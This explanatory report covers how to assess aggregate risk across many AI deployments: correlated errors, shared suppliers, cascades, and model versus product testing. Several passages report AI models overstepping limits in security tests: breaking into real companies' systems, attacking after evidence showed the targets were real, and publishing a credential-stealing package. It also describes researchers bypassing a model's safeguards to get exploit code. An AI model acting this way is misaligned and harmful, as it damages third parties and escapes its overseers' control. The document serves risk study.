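A sample also represents only the population it is drawn from. Pollsters try to give every voter a known chance of selection. Anthropic can do the same for conversations on its own services, but not for requests that other hosts handle, prompts it has promised not to keep, or models it did not make. A larger sample of Claude's consumer conversations would describe those conversations more precisely but leave out all the others. If each large host ran a similar system with the same categories, an assessor could combine the results and cover much more of the market. The combined results would still omit private copies of open-weight models and the consequences of each answer.

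### What a regulator could compel

The companies' reluctance to share information matters less if a government can order them to. A regulator could require the large hosts to report which models they run and how much people use them, and could ask product makers about their tools and permissions. It could keep the answers confidential to protect trade secrets. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 in 2025 suggests that a developer can reveal far more than most do and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to companies, which may value openness more than consumers do.

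A disclosure order works best when someone knows about a risk and keeps it confidential, which is the first of the three reasons that Reed and colleagues give. It does not cover a risk that its creator has not noticed, or one that arises only from a combination that nobody has tested. To find those risks, the regulator would have to order companies to look for problems, or combine the records and look itself.

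A host cannot produce customers' prompts after deleting them, so a regulator that wants these records has to ask for them before anything goes wrong. Requiring every host to keep every prompt would expose patients, clients and ordinary users to leaks and surveillance. A regulator could instead ask for totals, or for Clio-style summaries that the host produces before deleting the text. The regulator would then know roughly how people use the models but could not reconstruct a particular incident.

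Finally, a regulator has to know whom to ask. It can write to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and could in principle obtain a list of their business customers. It can also ask a laboratory about unreleased models, if it thinks to do so. But neither the regulator nor the developer has a list of the people who have downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

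## Adding up the risk: numbers, rates and shared failures

Even if a regulator obtained a complete list of deployments, private copies included, it would still have to convert the list into an estimate of harm. A simple method is to sort the deployments into kinds, such as shop chatbots and coding agents, and add up the harm to expect from each kind in a year:

expected harm = the sum, over every kind k, of nₖ × pₖ × sₖ.

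Here nₖ is the number of deployments of kind k, pₖ is the average number of harmful events that one of them causes in a year, and sₖ is the average severity of an event, in money, injuries or some other unit.

Suppose that 5,000 shop chatbots each pay two wrong refunds a year, at an average of €150. Their expected harm is €1.5 million a year. Suppose also that 50 programs approve large bank transfers, and that each has a 1% chance a year of making a €10 million error. Their expected harm is €5 million a year. In this example, the bank programs make up about 1% of the deployments and cause about three-quarters of the expected harm.

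The number and the rate have to use the same unit. Researchers often measure failures per question or per test run, while the available counts cover products, models or businesses. An assessor who knows a model's failure rate per conversation also needs the number of conversations, which hosts know but rarely publish.

Aggregate risk is the distribution of total harm from all deployments, including harm from their interactions. It gives the probability that the total harm in a year, H, exceeds any chosen amount. The sum above gives only the average of that distribution. An average of €6.5 million could mean about that much harm every year, or none for 99 years and €650 million in the hundredth.

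### What the sum leaves out

Expected harms can be added even when the failures that cause them depend on one another, so a shared cause of failure doesn't make the total wrong. But it does change how likely the harms are to happen together, which the total doesn't show.

A product may cause harm more often when it interacts with other systems than it did alone in a test, so the measured rates can be too low. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website. The package stole credentials from a security company that the model had no information about, after the company's scanner automatically installed it.

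Severity can also depend on how many failures happen at once. Suppose that ten hospitals in a region use AI software to sort emergency patients, and that each hospital's software fails on 1% of days. If the software fails at one or two hospitals, they can send patients to the others. Patients come to harm only when it fails at three or more hospitals on the same day. If the failures are independent, that happens about once in 24 years. If all ten hospitals rent the same model and every failure comes from that model, it happens about once in 100 days. The average number of hospital failures is the same in both cases, but harmful days are almost 90 times as frequent when the hospitals share a model.

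Finally, the sum includes harm that would have happened anyway. In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 would have prevented little of the harm from this technique. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, since the US government had restricted the model over the Amazon report.

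Assessing models one at a time can understate their total risk. If ten models can all help with the same attack, removing any one of them prevents nothing, so each developer can truthfully say that its model adds almost no risk. But removing all ten might prevent the attack. To estimate the total risk, an assessor should therefore compare the current situation with one in which none of the ten is available.

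### Three calculations

**A small rate and a large number.** OpenAI has announced that its models reach more than 1 billion active users, CTV News reports. Suppose that a service of about that size has 1.2 billion users a week and harms one user in a million each week. That makes

1,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,200 people a week,

or more than 62,000 cases a year. A one-week trial with 10,000 users would have a 99% chance of finding no case at all. If the cases are independent of one another, the weekly number will usually stay within about 70 of 1,200. A company that counted every case could therefore spot a rise to 1,400 quickly, although no individual user could tell that anything had changed.

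**The same average with a different spread.** Suppose that 1,000 products each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, however the failures are related. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, is

√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] ),

where n is the number of products, p is the chance of failure and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two products. A ρ of 0 means that the failures are independent, and a ρ of 1 means that all the products fail together or not at all.

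| Correlation between any two products | Expected failures a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

Someone studying two products would probably never notice a correlation of 0.01 between them, yet across 1,000 products the same correlation more than triples the standard deviation.

Shared failures also make past records misleading. If failures were independent, roughly ten products would fail in a year, and an assessor could estimate the failure rate from that year's record. If failures were fully shared, there would be a 90% chance of ten years passing without any. An assessor might then conclude that the products were safe, even though all 1,000 could fail at once in the eleventh year.

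**Uncertain inputs.** Suppose an assessor knows only that there are between 10,000 and 100,000 deployments, that each causes between 0.00001 and 0.001 harmful events a year on average, and that each event costs between €1,000 and €10,000. The expected harm is then between €100 and €1 million a year. This range spans a factor of 10,000 because the uncertainties in the three inputs multiply (10 × 100 × 10).

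That is the widest possible range, because it assumes all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. If each range is a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale and the errors are unrelated, the 90% interval for the result spans a factor of about 280. But the errors may well be related. An assessor who overlooks private copies of open-weight models will count too few deployments, and may also miss the deployments that cause harm most often.

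The calculation suggests that more research would help most by narrowing the estimate of the rate. If the errors are unrelated, narrowing that estimate from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 would reduce the range of the result from a factor of 280 to about 54, even without a better count of deployments. Learning the exact number of deployments would reduce it only to about 170.

### How often different models make the same mistake

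A 2021 Stanford report on foundation models warned of "homogenisation", in which many applications are built on a few models and inherit the same defects. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) made this measurable by defining outcome homogenisation as the extent to which different systems fail the same people. If two employers each reject 20% of applicants independently, 4% of applicants will be rejected by both. If the employers use the same software in the same way, 20% will be rejected by both. The paper's experiments suggested that training systems on the same data makes their outcomes more alike.

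Product makers can avoid sharing a model by buying from different developers, but different models may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested for this using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. They compared each pair of models only on questions that both got wrong, because two good models will agree on most of the right answers.

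On the second leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, when both models in a pair were wrong they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On the first, which usually had nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

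On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing an underlying design with about 8. Both effects are small next to the average of 42%, so a product maker that switches developers may avoid only a little of the overlap. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and designs. A company that wants two good models, one as a backup for the other, will therefore tend to choose a pair that make the same errors.

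Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting, and human test-takers fall for the same ones. An error in the answer key would also count against every model that got the question right, making the most accurate models look the most alike in their mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of AI models with those of human forecasters. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 questions about future events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the models are equally accurate, averaging their predictions reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with about 53% for three equally accurate people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. Because the human figures come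 from other research, differences between the questions might explain part of the gap. An event that surprised everyone would also raise the correlation among any group of forecasters.

A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), shows that a product that takes the majority answer from several models can be less accurate than one that uses only the best model. When models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote can't identify which model is right.

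These experiments measured wrong answers to test questions, so their results don't directly give the ρ of the 1,000 products. A shared wrong answer about Colombian inheritance law does no harm in a furniture shop, and one product's harness may catch a mistake that another's lets through. But the results do show that we can't treat products as independent just because they run on different developers' models.

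### Does a shared algorithm shut more people out?

Shared errors worry researchers most in hiring and lending, where one mistaken judgement could follow a person from company to company. They call the use of one algorithm across a field "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models firms that choose between a private ranking of the candidates and a common algorithm's ranking. Each firm may do best by choosing the common algorithm because it is more accurate than the firm's own judgement. But if they all choose it, they lose the independent opinions that would have caught some of its mistakes, and society can end up worse off than with less accurate but independent rankings. This can happen even without a shock that breaks the algorithm.

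Kim and colleagues simulated a version of this with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 firms had used the same ranking for the same job, 75% would have got none, so using different models left far fewer applicants without an interview, even though the models' errors overlapped. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have turned down.

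*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes the strongest criticism of the exclusion argument. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. The newer paper points out that if 90 firms each hire one person from 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A firm whose first choice has taken another job hires the next person on its list, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all.

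They work through a case with three candidates and two firms. If both firms use the same randomly chosen ranking, a given candidate misses out in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, so the chance is one in three either way. Monoculture changes who is left out, but it doesn't necessarily raise the number left out or the risk to any particular group. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises related work by Peng and Garg, who found that a shared algorithm can help applicants find suitable jobs but makes outcomes more variable for those at high risk.

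Hedden and Raghavan's reply is convincing when the number of jobs is fixed. They acknowledge that it fails if firms hire everyone whose score passes a fixed threshold, because a second algorithm then gives a rejected person a real second chance. Many uses of AI are more like the threshold case. A lender can usually lend to every applicant who qualifies, and when a medical chatbot recommends a wrong dose to one patient, no other patient gets a correct one as a result.

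They take the loss of independent opinions more seriously. They argue that a single system could, in principle, combine many algorithms and do at least as well as the firms would with separate ones. They are unsure whether this is practical, and the failed vote on Colombian law supports their doubt.

### When a shared supplier stops working

Outages are easier to observe than shared errors, because everyone affected notices at about the same time. On 20 October 2025, a fault disrupted Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia for much of the day. In its summary of the incident, Amazon traced the fault to a defect in the automated system that manages network addresses for one of its database services. The system left an address record empty, so other software could not find the database. Many businesses' services went down, including that of the AI search company Perplexity. A product maker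 that rented models from three developers but ran all its software in that region could have lost its entire service at once.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 had the opposite pattern. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government ordered it to block access for foreign nationals. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it suspended the model for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and by 9:59 pm API requests to the model were returning errors, according to *Grounded* in the newsletter AI Central. Anthropic restored access on its own services on 1 July and said Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds would follow as quickly as possible.

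A product maker with accounts at all three clouds would still have lost Fable 5, but a second model could have kept its product running. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the error messages directed users to one of them, Claude Opus 4.8. The damage was probably limited because the model had been public for only three days, so few companies had had time to depend on it. A similar order against a model that thousands of products had used for a year would be much more disruptive. No test of the model's abilities would have predicted this failure, because a legal order caused it.

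An assessor can't judge how independent two products are by counting their suppliers, because the products may share a model, a host, a legal jurisdiction or something that neither maker has thought to list.

### One testing company and four developers

Developers also use the same companies to test their models. Irregular, based in Tel Aviv, builds simulated computer networks in which AI models try to hack their way to hidden information. It has about 35 employees and is one of the few specialists in advanced security tests for AI, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which relays a CNBC report. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests run with Irregular.

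| Developer | When the first incident became public | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three models entered the systems of three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A model attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target |
| Meta | 5 August | A model exploited a security flaw in another company's service |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini entered three companies' systems with guessed or leaked passwords |

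The simulated networks were supposed to be cut off from the internet but were not. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and neither it nor Irregular knew that this was false. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and that Irregular said Meta's incident involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) describes the OpenAI case, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) likewise attributes Google's incidents to a misconfiguration by the company's testing partner.

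The four developers compete with one another and train their models separately, so a diagram of their supply chains might show no connection between them. They were connected through Irregular, the testing company, which the usual picture of the supply chain leaves out because no product contains anything it made.

The open connection, a shared fault in the test setup, was one cause of the incidents. The other was a tendency to attack that was present, to different degrees, in several developers' models. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised that view after a closer study, concluding that its models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When its researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the targets were real,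 the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports Google's statement that Gemini stopped once it recognised that it had reached real companies.

The incidents were rare and hard to find. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. It missed a set of runs that also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found that incident only while gathering records for an outside investigator. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

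Shared testing affects the total risk mainly through the estimated rates. If one company's tests missed a particular kind of harm, all its clients would underestimate pₖ, and an assessor who compared their reports could be wrongly reassured because the reports agreed. The 2026 incidents show that a mistake at Irregular, a company of 35 people, can affect four of the largest AI developers at once. The incidents don't show that its tests missed any harms, since they were failures to contain the models and none of the developers has said that Irregular's test results were wrong.

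### When one repair reaches every product

Sharing also helps, because one repair can reach every product that uses the shared component. Anthropic trained a new classifier to filter requests that use the Amazon researchers' technique, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Product makers did not each have to build their own. Similarly, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular also told Meta and Google about their incidents, which they might otherwise have taken much longer to find.

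Hedden and Raghavan argue that the cause of discrimination is easier to find and remove when every firm uses the same algorithm, because an investigator can trace unfair outcomes to its ranking. With many algorithms, the outcomes also depend on how the rankings combine and which firm hires first.

The example of the 1,000 products can show how much a central repair reduces harm. Suppose again that each product has a 1% chance a year of developing a fault. One faulty product in use for one day counts as one product-day of harm. A product maker working alone takes 30 days to find and repair a fault, while a developer repairs a shared fault in every product after 2 days. In the table, a bad year means 20 faulty products if faults are separate, and all 1,000 if the fault is shared.

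| Faults and repairs | Expected product-days a year | Product-days in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults, separate repairs | 300 | 600 |
| Shared fault, central repair | 20 | 2,000 |
| Shared fault, separate repairs | 300 | 30,000 |

With these invented numbers, sharing a model and a repair reduces the expected harm by a factor of 15 but makes a bad year more than three times worse. Someone who cares about average harm should therefore prefer the shared model, though it might not suit someone who worries that a very bad year would overwhelm hospitals or banks.

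The advantage depends heavily on how soon somebody notices the fault. If the developer took 180 days instead of 2, the expected harm would rise to 1,800 product-days, six times as much as with separate models. The Irregular incidents show that such delays happen. The earliest known incident dates from January, and the companies found the cause only in late July, after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Irregular could have closed the connection for every client at any time in those six months if anyone had known it was open. Fast repair also cannot prevent harm that is complete within minutes, such as the theft of a database.

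The fault has to lie in the component that the products share. Anthropic can change its classifier, but it can't correct a shop's refund limit or a database tool that deletes records without confirmation. Product makers also have to be able to tolerate the repair's side effects. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, so every coding product built on Fable 5 got the extra blocking along with the protection. Irregular's repair has a drawback too. In a statement reported in CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, the company argued that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet. Without that access, all of Irregular's clients may get safer tests that underestimate what their models could do.

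Copies of open-weight models belong in the table's last row, because each owner has to install the repair. The example's 30 days may be too low an estimate for these copies, since some owners will never install it.

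## What tests of models and tests of products miss

A developer can repair a shared fault only after somebody finds it. People look for faults by testing the model before release, testing the finished product, and monitoring the product once customers use it.

### What each kind of test measures

In a model evaluation, testers give a foundation model a set of questions or tasks and score its answers. Many evaluations measure general abilities, such as writing code, while others test for a property such as bias. In "red teaming", experts try to make the model misbehave. Evaluations make it easy to compare models, and they can reveal a fault that would appear in many products, such as wrong information about a medicine.

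Tests of foundation models are much weaker at predicting how a particular product will perform. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why by comparing foundation models with software built for one task. A bank that has bought a program to predict which borrowers will repay can test it against records of past loans. That test has a clear target, covers the kinds of input the program will receive, and gives the same result when someone else repeats it. A foundation model has no single task, so evaluators test general abilities and hope these predict performance in jobs the tests didn't include.

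A product test covers the whole application. The furniture shop could send its chatbot messages from invented customers and check every refund, which would expose a badly written system prompt or a missing payment limit. But the test covers only situations the tester thought of, and a tester who sees only the final reply may not know which component caused a mistake.

Monitoring collects logs, complaints and reports from real use, so it can find failures that nobody imagined, but only after they have happened and only if they leave a trace that someone examines. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that evaluators still tend to assume that failures are local and immediately visible in a system's output. If an agent saves a mistaken instruction in its memory in March and acts on it in June, a reviewer who reads one conversation at a time would miss the connection.

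| Method | Failures it is good at finding | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | False beliefs, dangerous abilities and weak refusals that many products could inherit | Faults in a product's tools, permissions, documents or settings |
| Product test | Wrong results in the situations that the tester expects | Unexpected uses, and interactions with other companies' systems |
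| Monitoring in use | Unexpected failures that users notice or logs record | Failures that nobody recognises, and harm that is complete before anyone looks |

### How effects build up in a cascade

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that tests of models and tests of finished products neglect what happens between the two. It uses "cascade" to mean the build-up of effects as components act on one another's inputs and outputs. One component can amplify, weaken or cancel the effect of another.

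The component cascade and the stakeholder cascade are two views of the same cascade. The first covers the parts and how their effects combine. The second covers the organisations and people who control those parts, each of whom can see and change only some of them. For example, a user's message may reach the model along with the user's saved preferences, the product maker's instructions and the platform's rules, some of which override others. If the answer is harmful, it may be hard to tell whose instruction caused it.

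Neumann and Singh sort the changes that components make into five kinds. The examples here use the furniture shop.

| Kind of transformation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentative | Adds information or abilities | Retrieval adds a paragraph from the returns policy |
| Behavioural | Changes how the model processes information | The system prompt tells the model to be brief |
| End-user contextual | Adds information about the individual user | The software adds the customer's earlier messages |
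| Restrictive | Removes or blocks content | The filter blocks another customer's address |
| Presentational | Changes the format | The website shows only the first three sentences |

Suppose the returns policy includes a warning not to sit at a table with a cracked leg, and the model puts this warning in the fourth sentence of its answer. Retrieval, the model and the website's formatting have all worked as intended, but the customer never sees the warning.

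Such problems are hard to test for because AI supply chains are non-modular (components blend), opaque (each organisation has a limited view) and dynamic (the chain changes, sometimes from one request to the next). Because components blend, tests of the parts don't reliably predict the behaviour of the whole. An open-weight model reduces opacity only a little, because the software around it can still be secret. A chain can be dynamic even without agents that choose their own tools, since a filter's output may determine which program runs next.

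### The workplace chatbot

Neumann and Singh illustrate the cascade with a hypothetical mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff.

1. An employee writes that she is feeling overwhelmed.
2. The company's software searches a private database and retrieves her recent messages about deadlines and working late.
3. An outside AI service assesses whether this is a mental-health crisis. It returns a positive result.
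4. The positive result triggers a crisis plan, which goes to the server that hosts the chatbot.
5. The server passes the plan and the background information to an open-weight model, which writes a therapeutic reply to someone in crisis.
6. The employee receives the reply, and the company now has a formal report of a high-priority mental-health case.

She may only have had a bad afternoon. A test of the open-weight model would probably find nothing wrong, because the model followed the crisis plan it received. The outside service might also pass a test on single messages, since her ordinary remark looked serious only alongside the retrieved messages about late nights. In the server's logs, the case would look like a crisis that the software detected and handled according to plan.

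A good product test could find the problem, but only if the tester supplied a realistic message history along with the remark. Even then, the tester would see an excessive reaction without knowing whether to change the search, the threshold for a crisis or the plan. Neumann and Singh similarly argue that tests of applications may detect the effect of a cascade without identifying its cause. They therefore propose supplementing tests of models and products with tools that trace a request through every component.

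### Experiments on interacting components

Neumann and Singh's paper is conceptual, with no experiment and no estimate of how often cascades cause harm. Other researchers have begun to measure interactions between components.

The most direct test is in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that improve their own harness by updating its memory, prompts, skills and tools. In one example, a prompt update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and a memory update adds a bank account to those the group may use. Bob gains access to the account only if both updates are made.

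For each pair of updates, they ran the original harness, each update alone, and both together. They kept only pairs for which the first three runs were safe and both updates left the agent able to do its job. They then counted the pairs that were unsafe together and checked the agent's actions to confirm that the combination was the cause. For groups of three updates, they also required every smaller combination to be safe.

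| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14%) | 15 of 138 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The result is more worrying because nobody designed the updates to cause harm. However, the percentages are not estimates for commercial products, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not aim to measure how common the failures are. They used one model, Qwen3-32B, and the large gap between the benchmarks suggests the rate depends heavily on the tasks.

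Instructions from a product maker and a user can also interfere with each other. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) describes a test in which the system prompt, the user's prompt, both or neither emphasised security. With neither, Gemini 3 Flash flagged 52.8% of the cases it should have flagged. A security-minded user prompt raised this to 67.4%, and a security-minded system prompt raised it to 98.5%. With both, the rate was only 85.7%. A product maker that tested its system prompt only with neutral questions would have expected a better result than security-conscious users got. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with a smaller drop from 97.8% to 93.1%.

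*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had marked which wrong answers could lead to serious harm. The table shows averages for four of the conditions.

| What the model received | Correct answers | High-risk errors | High-risk or unsafe errors made with high confidence |
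|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Passages from an ordinary search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| A correct explanation by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The multi-step search produced more correct answers than the ordinary one, but also more high-risk errors. A product maker choosing between them on accuracy alone would have picked the multi-step search.

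Wind and colleagues also calculated that the condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model's family for 8%. The choice of model could matter more than these figures suggest. Two of the six conditions used explanations that clinicians had written with the correct answer in front of them, which no real product could do. In the other four, average accuracy ranged only from 73.5% to 78.1%. Models in one family can also differ greatly in size, and the 8% excludes those differences.

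The experiment also supports testing models. On the 15 questions with the most high-risk errors, between 53% and 97% of the models chose a dangerous answer when given only the question. An evaluator could find those weaknesses without knowing anything about the hospital that would use the model.

Products from different companies can interact even if their makers have no dealings with each other. For example, job applicants use language models to write their CVs, and employers use them to rank the applicants. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports evidence that models favour CVs they wrote over equally good ones by people or other models. An employer that tested its software only on CVs written by people would miss this bias, because it depends on which tool the applicant used.

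Two recent papers prove that testing components separately cannot guarantee a safe system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) shows that two agents may together reach a forbidden ability that neither can reach alone, if the ability requires something from each. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that a list of approved agents does not solve the problem. Suppose two agents each hold a different customer's encrypted file, and two others each hold one of the two keys. A file is harmless when paired with the wrong key, but the right key exposes the customer's data. Every agent therefore belongs to at least one safe pair. Someone who approves agents one at a time must either approve all four and allow the leak, or ban an agent that would be harmless in another pair.

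These proofs show that dangerous combinations can exist, which also follows from Baum's argument about joining a language model to other programs. They don't indicate how many real products contain one.

### Should assessors test the model or its use?

Jeremie Harris argued before a Canadian parliamentary committee that the model itself is worth assessing, even if products built on it can differ this much. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that some risks come "irreducibly" from the model and that nobody can count the uses of a system like ChatGPT. It might be used in health care one day and space exploration the next, so a regulator who pursued each use separately would be playing "whac-a-mole".

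Harris applied this argument to the more extreme risks, such as those from general-purpose models that are highly aware of their situation. He also wanted rules for applications and called the two approaches complementary.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with few exceptions, nobody can judge a model's safety without specifying how people will use it. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may contain only a notice about an urgent project deadline. A model that writes it can't see the web page behind the link, so it can't distinguish the email from an ordinary one. To guarantee that it never helps with phishing, the model would have to refuse to write emails.

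In "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in places such as email scanners. They argue that red teams should assume any model can be misused and should focus on giving early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that built the strongest possible hacking system from its own model might discover a danger it could not fix, and so has a reason not to try.

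Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a narrower claim than its title suggests and is mainly about deliberate misuse. They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that it makes sense to study models to learn why people get bad medical or legal advice. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further and treats safety as a property only of the whole system, including the people and organisations around the technology. Taken literally, that would make it meaningless to call a model unsafe for recommending a lethal dose, although a hospital would want to know that the model does so before choosing it.

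*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to the essay, points out that safety measures sometimes make sense at the model level and sometimes elsewhere, so blanket rules against either are unhelpful. This is right, but it leaves open how to decide in a given case.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Harris asks what a system can do, much of which comes from the model, though the harness affects it too. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a particular output will cause harm, which often depends on facts the model doesn't have. Their phishing example also assumes that a person knows the harmful purpose and hides it from the model. That assumption fits agents less well, because they can gather information and choose targets themselves. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face without a criminal feeding them harmless-looking requests.

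### Which risks belong where

To decide where to test for a risk, an assessor can ask what else, besides the model's output, determines whether someone comes to harm.

| Risk | What else determines the harm | Where to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Nothing | The model and its filters |
| Help with a biological weapon | The user's skills, materials and laboratory | The model, in a strong harness |
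| A wrong dose of medicine | The documents that the product adds, and whether a doctor checks the answer | The model, then the product |
| Unfair rejection of job applicants | The job, the applicants and the employer's cut-off score | The product in use |
| Phishing emails | The web page behind the link | Customer accounts and email scanners |
| A false mental-health alarm at work | The message history, the crisis threshold and the plan | The complete product, with a trace of each step |

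There is a strong case for testing models themselves for weapons knowledge. Nobody sells a product as a weapons adviser, and a user who wanted such help would conceal the purpose, so an assessor who waited for a dangerous application to appear might not see one until after an attack. Wang and colleagues generally want regulators to concentrate on uses, but they accept rules based on a model's technical properties if three conditions are met: rules about uses are impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh its costs. They discuss biological weapons as a possible case, because a model might help untrained people or help design more lethal pathogens.

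A model test can't measure the whole risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the harder steps were in the laboratory, such as growing cells without killing them. They criticised an OpenAI study for comparing a model with the internet as a source of information without testing whether AI could help someone obtain a laboratory and materials. Wang and colleagues propose studying the whole "risk chain", from a person's intention to the design, production and release of a pathogen. An assessor would then identify the steps where the model removes an obstacle. Better advice may matter little if the person can't get the materials, but a great deal if their main obstacle was a lack of knowledge.

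The same model could rank job applicants for a warehouse and a law firm, and the same mistake could keep someone from getting an interview at one and change nothing at the other. An assessor needs to know who applied, whom the employer rejected and whether the rejected applicants could do the job. A model evaluation can show that a model rates its own writing more highly, but only the employer's data can show how many people lost an interview because of it.

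### Joining the two kinds of analysis

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) proposes connecting tests of models with the methods engineers use for aircraft and medical equipment. These engineers start from a hazard in a particular setting, such as a pump delivering the wrong dose, and work out which failures could cause it. They also look for a common cause that could defeat several protections at once.

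Under this proposal, developers would use their evaluations to identify general ways a model goes wrong, which McDermid and colleagues call "deviation classes". Product makers would then work out how each could affect their product in its setting. One class is poor performance on inputs that differ from the training data. Engineers working on a self-driving car trained in France would ask whether German road signs look different or mean something else, and whether that could lead the car onto an unsafe path.

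A safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, would join the two analyses, with one module for the general-purpose model and another for the system that uses it. In the workplace example, the open-weight model's developer could have reported in its module that the model follows a crisis plan without questioning whether there is a crisis. The employer would then have known to check the outside service's alarms.

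The proposal's weakness is that someone must analyse a component before knowing where it will be used. Car engineers already find this difficult with electric motors. One model of car may have a motor on each wheel and another a single motor on the rear axle, and each arrangement can fail in different ways. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor. McDermid and colleagues describe their deviation classes as speculative and say that engineers could not do the analysis by hand at the scale and speed of AI development. They suggest automating it, for example by inserting simulated errors into a system and observing the effects.

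Safety engineers may require fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours or operations, but McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to bypass a model's safeguards have succeeded in tens of per cent of cases. Adding several layers of protection could close part of that gap, provided they don't all fail for the same reason, as models trained on the same data might.

### The cost of testing every combination

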